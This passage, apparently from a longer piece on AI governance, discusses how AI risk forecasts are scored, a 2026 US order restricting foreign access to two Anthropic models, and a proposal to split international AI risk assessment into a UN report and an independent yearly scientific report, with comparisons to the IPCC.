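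Scoring takes staff time, and authors who know they will be scored may prefer safe questions. The questions also need careful wording. LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

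Pouget and colleagues proposed a larger change, which was to produce two reports instead of one. The UN would publish a broad report every few years and involve governments closely, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, with a permanent home at a body such as the OECD, the International Science Council or a network of national AI safety institutes. Governments would be more likely to accept findings they had helped to write, while the scientists could work faster and explore uncertain scenarios more freely.

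They worried that political involvement would dilute the findings, especially those on how likely future scenarios are, and noted that critics accuse the IPCC of being too optimistic for the sake of compromise. The sea-level record gives that accusation little support, since the text became more alarming during the 2007 approval. Speed is a better reason to keep the yearly report separate.

The UN did not follow this plan, so there are now two expert-led reports and none that governments have agreed to line by line. Government approval would give the UN report more political weight, but would probably make it impossible to publish every year. Keeping two reports means readers have to reconcile documents that already define loss of control differently.
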